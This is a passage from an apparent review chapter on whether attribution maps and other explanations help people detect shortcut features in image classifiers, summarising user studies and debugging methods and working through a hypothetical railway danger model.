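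Participants may also have had good reason to consider danger, since they were asked how well the AI had done "its job", and on a railway it is sensible to treat missing a person on the track as the more serious error. But a few participants marked the AI down for highlighting people who were obviously not in danger, although its task was to highlight everybody. Others thought it should have marked a pram as a person because there might be a child inside. These participants were evidently rating a different task from the one in the instructions.

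The AI's errors in these experiments were easy to see, and the ellipses marked what it had found without explaining why. The results therefore show how people weigh wrong answers but not whether they detect faulty features. They still make it more plausible that participants in Müller and Klausing's later experiment rated how much the background matters to danger rather than whether the AI used it.

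### Convincing explanations and wrong answers

An explanation can make people more willing to accept a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 2021, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested whether attribution maps help people recognise wrong answers (*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*). They recruited 320 lay users and gave about half of them images of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half images of dog breeds. Participants saw a photograph, the model's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct.

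All but one group also saw an explanation. Two kinds of map, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, came from the model. Extremal perturbation searches for the small area of the picture that makes the model most confident. A third kind of map highlighted whatever object stood out, without using the model. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that the model represented most similarly to the photograph. The table shows the average share of correct decisions.

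| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did no better with the model's maps than with the unrelated map, but they did significantly better with similar training images than with Grad-CAM. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or training images than with the confidence score alone.

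These figures come from an unusually difficult set of pictures. The model had misclassified two-thirds of them, and the researchers had slightly altered half of those to fool it. If each participant saw the same mixture, someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored in the dog task.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered pictures in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap did better, reaching up to 88.8%. But the one heatmap unrelated to the model also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from pointing people to the object rather than showing how the model worked.

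Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguished people's willingness to accept a model's answer from their ability to judge it. Their 139 participants saw a picture, its true label and an explanation, but not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model was right, which it was in half of the cases. The table shows how often participants believed the model was right. SHAP is another attribution method.

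| Explanation | When it was right | When it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75% | 36% | 40 |
| Grad-CAM | 78% | 58% | 21 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| SHAP | 34% | 22% | 12 |
| LIME | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 |

Participants were more than twice as likely to believe the model was right when they saw a Grad-CAM map as when they saw a SHAP map, whether or not it was right. The two methods differed much less in how well they helped people distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, and plain confidence scores helped more than either. Each participant answered only four questions per method, so the averages are more informative than any individual's score.

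Noticing a shortcut can even cause a participant to fail this task. Suppose a heatmap for a picture of a wolf highlights only the snow. The participant might reasonably guess that the model got the animal wrong. If the model had answered "wolf", her guess would count as an error, even though she had noticed the sort of feature an evaluator should worry about.

HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim and others (not the Kim who introduced TCAV), measured trust directly. Müller's review of attribution maps cites it as a case where maps increased people's trust but did not improve the performance of people and AI together. According to the review, the maps helped only when the model's predictions were correct. This finding, too, concerns wrong answers. If a model gave right answers for a bad reason, people would still trust it more, and that trust would seem justified in a test that scores only answers.

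### Working out the rule

Evaluators can't object to a feature unless they know what it is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how people's ability to identify the feature depends on the accuracy of the explanation. The task was synthetic so that none of the 200 participants could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a jagged curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign the curve to class A or class B. The AI based its decision on one stretch of the curve, which contained an added peak in class A and an added valley in class B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the right stretch.

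The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped with the relevant stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one of these versions. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. The table gives the results, and its last column shows how many people correctly described the AI's rule afterwards.

| Overlap with the relevant stretch | Correct predictions | Described the rule |
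|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than at 100% (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2 points). Lowering the overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because most people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

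In the group shown fully accurate heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The other 11 could anticipate the answers but couldn't name the feature behind them, so they couldn't ask whether it was relevant. This is a concern for anyone who relies on people to review explanations. A pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words, though, and a concrete object such as a bridge would be easier to name.

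People also overestimated their understanding. When the heatmaps had 55% overlap, participants' predictions were hardly better than chance, but 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully accurate heatmaps. Answers to the five rating questions correlated with prediction accuracy only in the fully accurate group, and not strongly even there.

The experiment tests whether people can find a model's rule, but not whether they recognise a faulty one, because the AI always followed the correct rule. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the model separately from the accuracy of the explanation, so that some participants see an accurate explanation of a model that relies on the wrong pattern. The railway evaluator who sees accurate explanations of the location-only model is in this situation.

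### From single cases to a verdict

An evaluator usually has to combine many cases into one judgement, and may not do so by averaging them. In the person-detection experiments, participants rated sequences with mistakes lower than the average of their own ratings for the ten photographs. In the first experiment, the difference was 8.3 points for people who were hard to see and 15.1 for people in plain sight.

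In the same experiment, ratings did not fall steadily as mistakes increased. The average was 68.9 when a person was missing from two of the ten photographs and 55.5 when they were missing from three, but it was no lower when they were missing from all ten (57.8). Two kinds of mistake together also lowered the rating by less than the sum of their separate effects. A false alarm lowered it from 95.1 to 78.8 if the AI had found everybody, but only from 71.5 to 65.1 if it had also missed somebody. These last two pairs of ratings come from different groups of participants, so the comparison is approximate.

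If evaluators treat irrelevant features as they treat wrong answers, one strikingly bad explanation could lead them to reject a model, while a mild fault in every explanation might barely lower their rating. A model that uses an irrelevant feature alongside relevant ones would often show this milder, recurring fault. This extrapolation from wrong answers to irrelevant features would need its own test.

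The order of the cases could matter too. An experiment by Nourani and others (2021) suggested that people who see an AI's correct decisions first rely on it too much, and people who see its errors first underestimate it. Participants in that experiment chose which cases to inspect and couldn't correct the AI. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested order effects with 713 people in a task closer to how developers might collect corrections.

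Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face. A box supposedly marked the area that had led a classifier to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, and the researchers controlled which boxes were in the right place.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and the classifier's box was correct in 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The order of the errors had only a small effect. On difficult photographs with a misplaced box, the position participants finally chose overlapped with the classifier's box by 19% on average in the group that saw more errors early, and by 24% in the other two groups. Seeing many errors at the start apparently made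 people slightly less inclined to follow the classifier when they were unsure.

Their opinions of the classifier didn't show this. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its accuracy and trustworthiness at an average of 3.06 when it improved, 3.11 when it stayed the same and 3.13 when it got worse. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.3 points for the difference between the first and last groups, so order probably had no large effect on these ratings.

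In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, while the second session was the same for everybody. The first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the classifier in the second, or on how they rated it. It did affect how accurately they corrected misplaced boxes, but only by one or two percentage points. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of work.

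This study comes closer than most to testing faulty features. Every photograph contained a face, so the classifier's answer was always right, and only its supposed reason could be wrong. People corrected most of these reasons well, at least when the face was easy to find. But they knew the box should enclose the face, and they could check each photograph separately. A railway evaluator has to work out what is relevant, and may need to compare several pictures before she suspects the bridge. The order of the pictures could matter more there, because an early impression might determine what she looks for in later ones.

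### Tasks in which attribution maps help

The mixed results fit a pattern that Müller found across 68 user studies from 52 publications. Some studies asked people to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer, estimating whether it was right or looking for biases. Others asked people to classify the image themselves with the AI's help. Attribution maps improved performance more often when people were judging the AI, but many studies found that the maps had no effect or even made performance worse.

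The maps usually helped people judge the AI only when its answer was wrong, and helped them classify images only when its answer was right. This makes sense if people use maps to look for evidence. A map for a correct answer can direct someone to the part of an X-ray that matters, while a map for a wrong answer may highlight something odd that reveals the error.

The pattern isn't encouraging for someone checking a model for a shortcut on same-source images. The location-only model would misclassify about three of 60 random railway photographs, so a map would have few chances to help in this way. The classifiers in the wolf and husky experiments made mistakes far more often.

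But tasks about the AI vary, and a pattern that holds for predicting answers may not hold for finding biases. An artefact such as a watermark can look suspicious on a correctly classified picture, as it did in the horse photographs. The review also left out simulated AI systems and studies that used only concept images, so it doesn't cover the kind of explanation used in Müller and Klausing's experiment.

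The choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference across the studies. The results also depended on the comparison, since a map that looks useful compared with no help can look useless compared with a simple confidence score. Müller found only limited evidence on whether the effects depend on who views the maps.

### Two kinds of expertise

An evaluator could benefit from knowing about AI or the subject. Someone who knows about AI may expect shortcuts and understand what a heatmap can show, while a subject expert can tell whether a highlighted feature is relevant. For example, a machine-learning engineer might immediately suspect the text in the corner of an X-ray but not know whether a shadow near the heart matters, while a radiologist might be able to judge the shadow but not think to suspect the text.

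The evidence on AI expertise is weak. Labarta and colleagues found no sign that experience with machine learning affected how well people recognised wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that 11 AI experts, like their lay users, did significantly better with similar training images than with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but so small a group shows little more than that the experts' results pointed in the same direction. Both studies concern wrong answers. Adebayo and colleagues tested faulty features, and a quarter of their participants worked in machine learning, but the median rating of all the unwarned participants still fell short of a rejection.

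Knowing the subject seems to help people recognise wrong answers. Lay users in Nguyen and colleagues' study did better than the automatic confidence rule on unaltered ImageNet pictures. They did worse than the rule on dog breeds, which most of them didn't know well, at about 76% against 81%. The researchers think familiarity explains the difference. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways; for example, dog breeds look more alike than most everyday objects.

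Medical training didn't protect people from convincing explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI that was right 70% of the time named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was present. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both.

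Averaged over all cases, none of the explanations made a significant difference. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a text than with only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They also preferred the texts, ranking the system with texts first on average and the one with maps last, behind the system with no explanations. They believed the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with texts, although all the systems had the same accuracy.

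Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. The texts did the most harm when they were largely correct but the advice was wrong, because participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. With the map and text together, participants did better than without an explanation if good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice. The paper reports this improvement as 4.3 percentage points in one place and 6.3 in another. Many of the other differences were significant only at the .05 level, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain.

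An explanation can be clinically correct without describing how the model reached its diagnosis. For example, a text can correctly describe a shadow on the lung even if the model recognised the hospital's metal token. Kayser and colleagues trained their system to write explanations from sentences in real radiology reports. Radiologists don't justify a diagnosis of pneumonia by pointing to a token, so a system trained on their reports is unlikely to mention one. A doctor could find such a text medically sound precisely because it omits the shortcut, whereas a map could at least highlight the token.

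The study measured whether clinicians recognised wrong advice, so it can't show how they would have responded to correct advice based on a faulty feature. Its scoring would also count some useful suspicion as an error. Suppose a map highlights the token on the X-ray of a patient who has pneumonia. A doctor who distrusts the advice for that reason and answers "not present" would misdiagnose the patient despite correctly spotting a flaw in the model. With maps alone, accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points when the explanation and the advice differed in quality, and some of this loss may have come from doctors who sensibly distrusted a bad explanation.

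Train drivers are the obvious experts on the railway, and those in *Beyond object identification* relied heavily on context when they assessed the risk of a collision, paying close attention to people's actions and mental states. The participants in the person-detection experiments judged danger almost entirely by position. They may have lacked the drivers' knowledge, or ignored such cues because they didn't expect an AI to understand them.

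A driver would probably notice sooner than a layperson that a model ignores whether somebody is about to step onto the track. She might also be more willing to accept the bridge as relevant, because she uses the surroundings herself and can think of reasons why people take more risks at certain places. She could recognise the bridge as irrelevant only if she knew that the photographs came from a collection in which the location happened to match the label, and she wouldn't learn that from driving.

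## Review methods that make the failures easier to find

A reviewer who sees only the railway model's decisions and explanations has to notice the repeated bridge herself and then work out what it means. Some procedures help her by showing what the model does when one part of a photograph changes, by searching for suspicious features so that she only has to judge them, or by using her judgements to retrain the model. Researchers have tested most of these procedures on models with planted shortcuts, but rarely with more than a few people.

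### Pairs of images that differ in one feature

Changing one feature of an image and recording the model's output directly tests whether the model uses that feature, but a pacemaker is hard to remove from a chest X-ray without damaging the rest of the picture. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) makes such edits with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a realistic picture step by step. The method alters the X-ray until a second classifier, trained to recognise pacemakers, changes its answer, whereas an ordinary counterfactual explanation alters a picture until the model under review changes its answer. Weng and colleagues then compare the reviewed model's outputs for the original and altered X-rays.

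To remove a pacemaker, the method goes through these steps:

1. It adds noise to the X-ray up to a chosen level.
2. It estimates what the noisy picture $x_t$ would look like without noise, using $\bar{x}_t = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\bar{\epsilon})/\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$. Here $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the generator's estimate of the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
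3. It calculates which changes to this estimate would make the second classifier more confident that there is no pacemaker, with a penalty for departing from the original.
4. It removes a little noise and moves the picture in that direction.
5. In the second half of the process, it also restores the original wherever the estimate hardly differs from it. This confines the changes to a small area.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

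An earlier method reran the whole generator at every step to get a clean picture. The estimate in step 2 cut the time for 1,000 portraits from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

Weng and colleagues tested the pairs on classifiers for enlarged hearts, varying how many of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart also showed a pacemaker. The fourth column of the table gives the average size of the change in confidence when they added or removed a pacemaker, and the last column gives the average drop in confidence when they removed one.

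| Enlarged hearts with a pacemaker in training | AUROC, same-source test | AUROC, balanced test | Size of change | Fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The changes were larger for the more biased models, and this also held for chest drains, rulers beside skin lesions and smiles in portraits. But even with the model trained on balanced data, confidence changed by 0.12 on average, probably because the edits disturbed other details too. A reviewer with only the 75% model couldn't conclude much from a value of 0.15. The last column is more useful because unrelated rises and falls cancel out.

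The reviewer should also test both removing the shortcut and adding it. When the shortcut was a chest drain and the disease was a collapsed lung, removing drains lowered the most biased model's confidence by only 0.04 on average, while adding them raised it by 0.22.

A large fall shows that the model uses the pacemaker, but not whether it also uses the heart. To find that out, a reviewer would need a second set of pairs that change the heart and keep the pacemaker. The AUROC of 0.58 on balanced data suggests that the most biased model used little besides the pacemaker, but calculating it requires a diagnosis for every test image, which the paired test does not.

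The reviewer also has to suspect the pacemaker beforehand and have labelled examples of it. The generator may have learned the same correlation and alter the heart along with the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the second classifier only on X-rays of diseased patients. They didn't test whether people interpret the pairs correctly. In a study by Sixt and colleagues, participants found a colour bias more often with counterfactual images, but some also suspected the background because of tiny changes in it.

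### Counting the changes over a dataset

One pair may show a peculiarity of one picture. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, therefore count changes over many pictures. A segmentation program divides each picture into named parts, such as "rock" or "tree". Another program blurs, recolours or repaints one part at a time, and the classifier labels the result. The count for a name $l$ is

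$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{name}(S_x^j) = l \ \text{ and } \ g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\big]$$

where $S_x^j$ is part $j$ of picture $i_x$, $c_x$ is the classifier's original answer and $g$ is its answer after the edit. The bracket counts 1 if the part has the right name and the edit changed the answer, and 0 otherwise.

In one test, a classifier was trained to recognise six activities, and all the training photographs of climbing showed natural rock walls. It was right on 99.43% of the training pictures but 21.41% of test pictures with different surroundings. For the climbing class, rock accounted for 46.2% of the changed answers, followed by trees at 11.7%. This is consistent with the low test accuracy, although a part can also rank first because it is common or covers much of the picture.

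A second test shows that the ranking of picture parts depends on which pictures are counted. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a collection of horses and zebras. Editing a watermark changed the answer in only 1.2% of all pictures, compared with 5.3% for trees and 4.6% for grass. When they counted only the pictures in which the program had detected the part, watermarks ranked first at 24.5%, followed closely by banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%), which they had not added. Reviewers can use a table like this to choose what to investigate, but they can't tell from the frequencies alone which parts indicate a fault.

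A reviewer can find a feature she didn't suspect only if the segmentation program has a label for it. The general program used here had 133 labels, but "watermark" wasn't one of them, so Hinns and Martens used another program and set it to look for watermarks. A railway reviewer who hadn't thought of the bridge could find it this way only if "bridge" were already on the list.

The edits can also cause unintended changes. Replacing the water around rowing boats with grass changed the answer for about 70% of the water areas, but the repainting program sometimes distorted the faces of people in the boats. Repainting the water as different water would show how much of the effect comes from the repainting itself, much as Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds did for pasted objects.

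If the table covers both the object and its surroundings, it can sometimes show whether a model uses the surroundings in addition to the object or instead of it. For the location-only railway model, removing the crossing changes every "dangerous" answer and moving the person changes none. For the near-and-at-A model, either edit alone changes the answer. The method works badly for the near-or-at-A model because, when someone is near the tracks at A, the person's position and the location are each enough for a "dangerous" answer, so removing one leaves the other. In the usual railway collection, removing the crossing would change only 5% of this model's "dangerous" answers at A. Editing two parts at once would help, but Hinns and Martens edited only one at a time. They demonstrated the tables themselves and didn't give them to independent reviewers.

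### Searching for features that nobody named

Kang and colleagues' method of removing one patch at a time needs no list of names. Besides the average influence of patches inside and outside the object's box, they calculated a ratio of the largest influences:

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\,\text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the fall in the model's confidence when patch $k$ is missing. The ratio can reveal a small artefact that disappears in an average. Suppose the object covers 46 of the 196 patches, with an average influence of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.10. One patch outside it contains a hospital tag and has an influence of 0.30, and the other 149 have none. The ratio of the averages is then only 0.1, but the ratio of the maxima is 3.

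Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred ImageNet pictures with high scores and found a mixture of causes. In some, the model responded to a watermark. In sports pictures, it often responded to the players. Some boxes covered the wrong thing, such as a few plants in a whole field of rapeseed, and some classes were almost the same, such as "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". Table-tennis balls and ice-hockey pucks were among the highest-scoring classes because the object often filled about one patch at most, so the model had to use the rest of the scene.

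Small objects also raise the ratio by chance. If influence were scattered at random and the box covered 20 of the 196 patches, the most influential patch would be outside the box about 90% of the time. High scores are therefore useful for deciding which pictures to inspect first, but someone still has to judge each one. The researchers judged the pictures themselves, and the paper doesn't measure how well other people would do.

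The ratio also can't show whether the model uses one area in addition to the other or instead of it. A ratio of 3 could come from influences of 0.30 and 0.10, which suggest that the model uses both areas, or from 0.03 and 0.01, which are weak evidence about either. The reviewer should look at the separate values, and then remove whole areas in case several patches contain the same clue. She doesn't have to suspect a particular feature beforehand, but somebody has to mark the relevant area, and the method won't isolate a tint that covers the entire picture.

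### People who mark concepts for removal

A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for a set of concepts and then calculates the label from those scores. Human judgement is easier to use with such a model because a reviewer can reject a concept once for all pictures. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, six graduate students in computer science reviewed concepts this way. The concepts were either image patches (roughly 100 to 200 per model) or words such as "forest" and "hooked beak" (about 10 to 30 per model).

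The students worked on two tasks, telling land birds from water birds and cats from dogs. The irrelevant feature was the background in the first task and the indoor or outdoor setting in the second. Two students reviewed each trained copy of a model. The table shows how closely the two students agreed, and the average worst-group accuracy before and after the researchers used their marks.

| Concepts and task | Agreement | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | Removed, new method |
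|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 97.9% | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 82.4% | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 51.4% | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 44.8% | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Agreement was high for patches and low for words. If the percentages give the share of concepts on which two students made the same choice, two students choosing at random would agree on about 50%. High agreement doesn't prove that the marks were right, because both students could have overlooked the same concept.

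Removing concepts slightly helped the models with patches but harmed the models with words, possibly because those models had few other concepts left to use. Ordinary retraining on the same biased pictures often brought the problem back. In one bird model, "water" and "bamboo" replaced rejected concepts such as "lake" and "forest".

The new method therefore changes the training data as well. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the real combinations of rejected concepts and labels from combinations with shuffled labels. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that combination $i$ comes from the shuffled set, training picture $i$ gets the weight

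$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1 - \eta_i}$$

In the railway collection, 47.5% of the photographs are dangerous scenes at A, but shuffling the labels would reduce this to 25%. These photographs get a weight of $0.25/0.475 \approx 0.53$. Dangerous scenes elsewhere make up 2.5%, so their weight is $0.25/0.025 = 10$. Each exception counts 19 times as much as an ordinary photograph, and location no longer predicts danger in the weighted data. Because a network might memorise a few exceptions, the method also inserts rejected concepts into photographs with low weights and keeps their labels.

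Worst-group accuracy rose by 4.8 to 26.1 percentage points. The largest gain, for birds described in words, was also the least certain, because that result had a standard deviation of 16.2 points over the six sessions. The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, mark the concepts described in words in place of the students. Worst-group accuracy was then 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs, close to the students' results given this variation. General knowledge is evidently enough to recognise that a forest isn't part of a bird, but a hospital's tag or a particular bridge might be harder to judge.

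The students didn't need to suspect a particular feature, but their instructions told them to look for spurious ones. Their marks alone also don't establish whether the model uses spurious features in addition to valid ones or instead of them. To find out, a reviewer would have to remove the rejected concepts and test how well the model still performs.

### Teachers who reject misleading changes

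In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) ask people a simpler question, whether the relevant feature has changed. They use the counterfactual method that Delzer and Bender compared with other corrections. Suppose the generator removes the bridge from a photograph and the railway model switches from "dangerous" to "safe". The human teacher rejects this change because the person is still standing beside the track, and the altered picture goes into the training set with the label "dangerous".

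The teacher only has to check the person's distance from the tracks. She can do this without noticing that the bridge repeats or knowing what a shortcut is. This check may suit people better than reviewing concept images, since Müller and Klausing's participants clearly responded to the relevant features but hardly to the background. Nobody has yet compared the two tasks directly.

Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on the task of judging a small square's brightness: a network trained on data without the correlation, a human, a program that checked whether the change lay inside the square, and a random teacher that accepted half of the changes. After one round, the first three had improved the model, the network most of all. The random teacher had reduced it to guessing, so the improvement came from the teachers' judgements, not just the extra pictures.

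The human test was easy. People judged whether a square had become lighter or darker, and the correlation was weaker than in the main experiments (0.6 compared with 0.96 on the researchers' scale). The results for faces, tissue samples and ovarian follicles all come from network teachers. The random control shows that the model can't improve if half of the judgements are wrong, but not how many errors it could tolerate.

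The teacher's feedback also depends on what the generator produces. The method improved average group accuracy on tissue samples only with the researchers' preferred generator. With three others, including Weng and colleagues' method, accuracy stayed the same or fell. But a good generator can create exceptions that the original data lack. In the experiments with squares and faces, the method still worked when the irrelevant feature matched the label in every training picture.

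Bender and colleagues choose between retrained models using feedback accuracy, the share of changes to held-out pictures that the teacher accepts. A model that uses only distance should score close to 100%, and one that uses only location close to 0%. If a model uses both, its score depends on which feature the generator changes first, so a model with a high score may also use location.

### Training a model to give better explanations

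Another way to use human knowledge is to mark the relevant part of each training picture and penalise the model when its attribution map highlights something else. If $\xi_i$ is the share of the map's importance on pixel $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, the developers can minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i (1 - E_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the share of importance outside the relevant area, multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$. A model can reduce the penalty by relying less on the background. It can also reduce it by changing its gradients so that the map looks better while the background still affects its decisions.

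Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested which of these happens. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In the shifted test, it matched only as often as expected by chance with ten classes.

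Methods that constrained the maps increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they increased accuracy on the shifted test by at most 1.6 points. Training on additional pictures of only the clothing increased accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. It was less reliable for tints, because the cut-out clothing keeps its colour. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the shifted test, so a developer without such a test might get smaller gains.

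Dembinsky and colleagues tested what the models used by showing them pictures with only the clothing and pictures with only the shortcut. High accuracy on the second kind and low accuracy on the first suggests that a model uses the shortcut instead of the clothing. High accuracy on both means that either feature can be enough, which is one form of using the shortcut in addition to the clothing. They mainly report the difference between the two accuracies, but they also show the separate values. A reviewer needs both values because a difference of zero can mean that both are high or both are low.

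In one case with a coloured patch, a combination of methods improved accuracy, reduced the model's reliance on the patch and moved the explanation maps towards the clothing. But the maps became less accurate descriptions of what affected the model's answers. The researchers suggest that the training changed the maps more than it changed the model's behaviour. A reviewer who used such maps to approve a model could be too optimistic. She might do better with explanations made by hiding parts of the picture, since training on gradient maps changed these less.

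These results aren't evidence against Bender and colleagues' approach, because their teacher's judgements change the training pictures, not the maps. They do suggest testing the retrained model's behaviour before trusting its new explanations. No people took part in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment. The program already had the locations of the clothing pixels, so nobody had to suspect the shortcut, but someone reviewing a real system would have to suspect it and mark the relevant area correctly.

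### A review of the railway classifier

Suppose a reviewer receives a railway model and 1,000 held-out photographs, each showing a person. The photographs show 475 dangerous and 25 safe scenes at A, and 25 dangerous and 475 safe scenes elsewhere. The model follows the near-and-at-A rule, but the reviewer knows only that it is right on 975 photographs.

She first searches for candidates. She draws a box around each person and the nearest stretch of track, because distance depends on both, and removes patches outside the box. She also makes a frequency table of named parts. She includes scenes with either answer, since this model reacts to the crossing only when somebody is near the tracks. Her list includes the crossing, a signal box and the sky.

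Next, a train driver and someone who knows how the photographers chose the scenes each mark the candidates independently. The driver may think that people take more risks at the crossing, while the other person may know that the photographers staged most of the dangerous scenes there. If they disagree, the crossing stays on the list, because missing a shortcut would be worse than running an unnecessary test.

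The reviewer then edits the photographs that the model labels dangerous. She removes the crossing where there is one, and in a separate edit she moves people away from the tracks. She also makes two sets of simplified pictures with equal numbers of each label. One set shows people and tracks on a grey background. The other shows places without people, and she scores "dangerous" as correct at A and "safe" as correct elsewhere. The table gives the results she would get for each of the five rules if the edits were perfect.

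| Rule | Answer changes without the crossing | Answer changes when the person moves away | Accuracy, person and tracks only | Accuracy, place only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Near and at A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Near or at A | 5% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Location only | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Weighted sum | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Her results match the second row, so the model needs both the crossing and the person's distance to recognise danger. Only the distance-only rule and the weighted sum would give the same results as each other, and she could tell them apart by recording scores, because removing the crossing always lowers the weighted sum by 2.

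Edits aren't perfect, so she also repaints an equally large part of each scene that shouldn't affect the answer. If this changes the answer nearly as often, the editing itself may be causing the changes. The 50% on grey backgrounds could also mean that the model does poorly on unfamiliar pictures. Here, the unedited photographs support her conclusion, since all 25 of the model's mistakes are on photographs of people near the tracks at places other than A.

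To correct the model, the developers generate changed versions of their training photographs and ask a teacher whether the person's distance from the tracks has changed. Suppose the training set also contains 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, and the generator removes the crossing from all 475 dangerous scenes at A. The teacher rejects these changes, and the developers add the pictures to the training set as dangerous scenes. The near-and-at-A rule would now be wrong on 500 of 1,475 training pictures instead of 25 of 1,000, so learning distance would improve the model's training accuracy much more than before.

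This could introduce a new shortcut, because all the repainted pictures show dangerous scenes and the network might learn to recognise traces of the repainting. The developers should also repaint a similar number of safe scenes, without changing the people's distance from the tracks.

Finally, the reviewer repeats the edits with a different program and tests the model on unedited photographs from places that appear in neither collection. If the model recognises the danger in all of 59 randomly chosen dangerous scenes, she can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such scenes. She would need about 3,000 scenes with no misses to show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.
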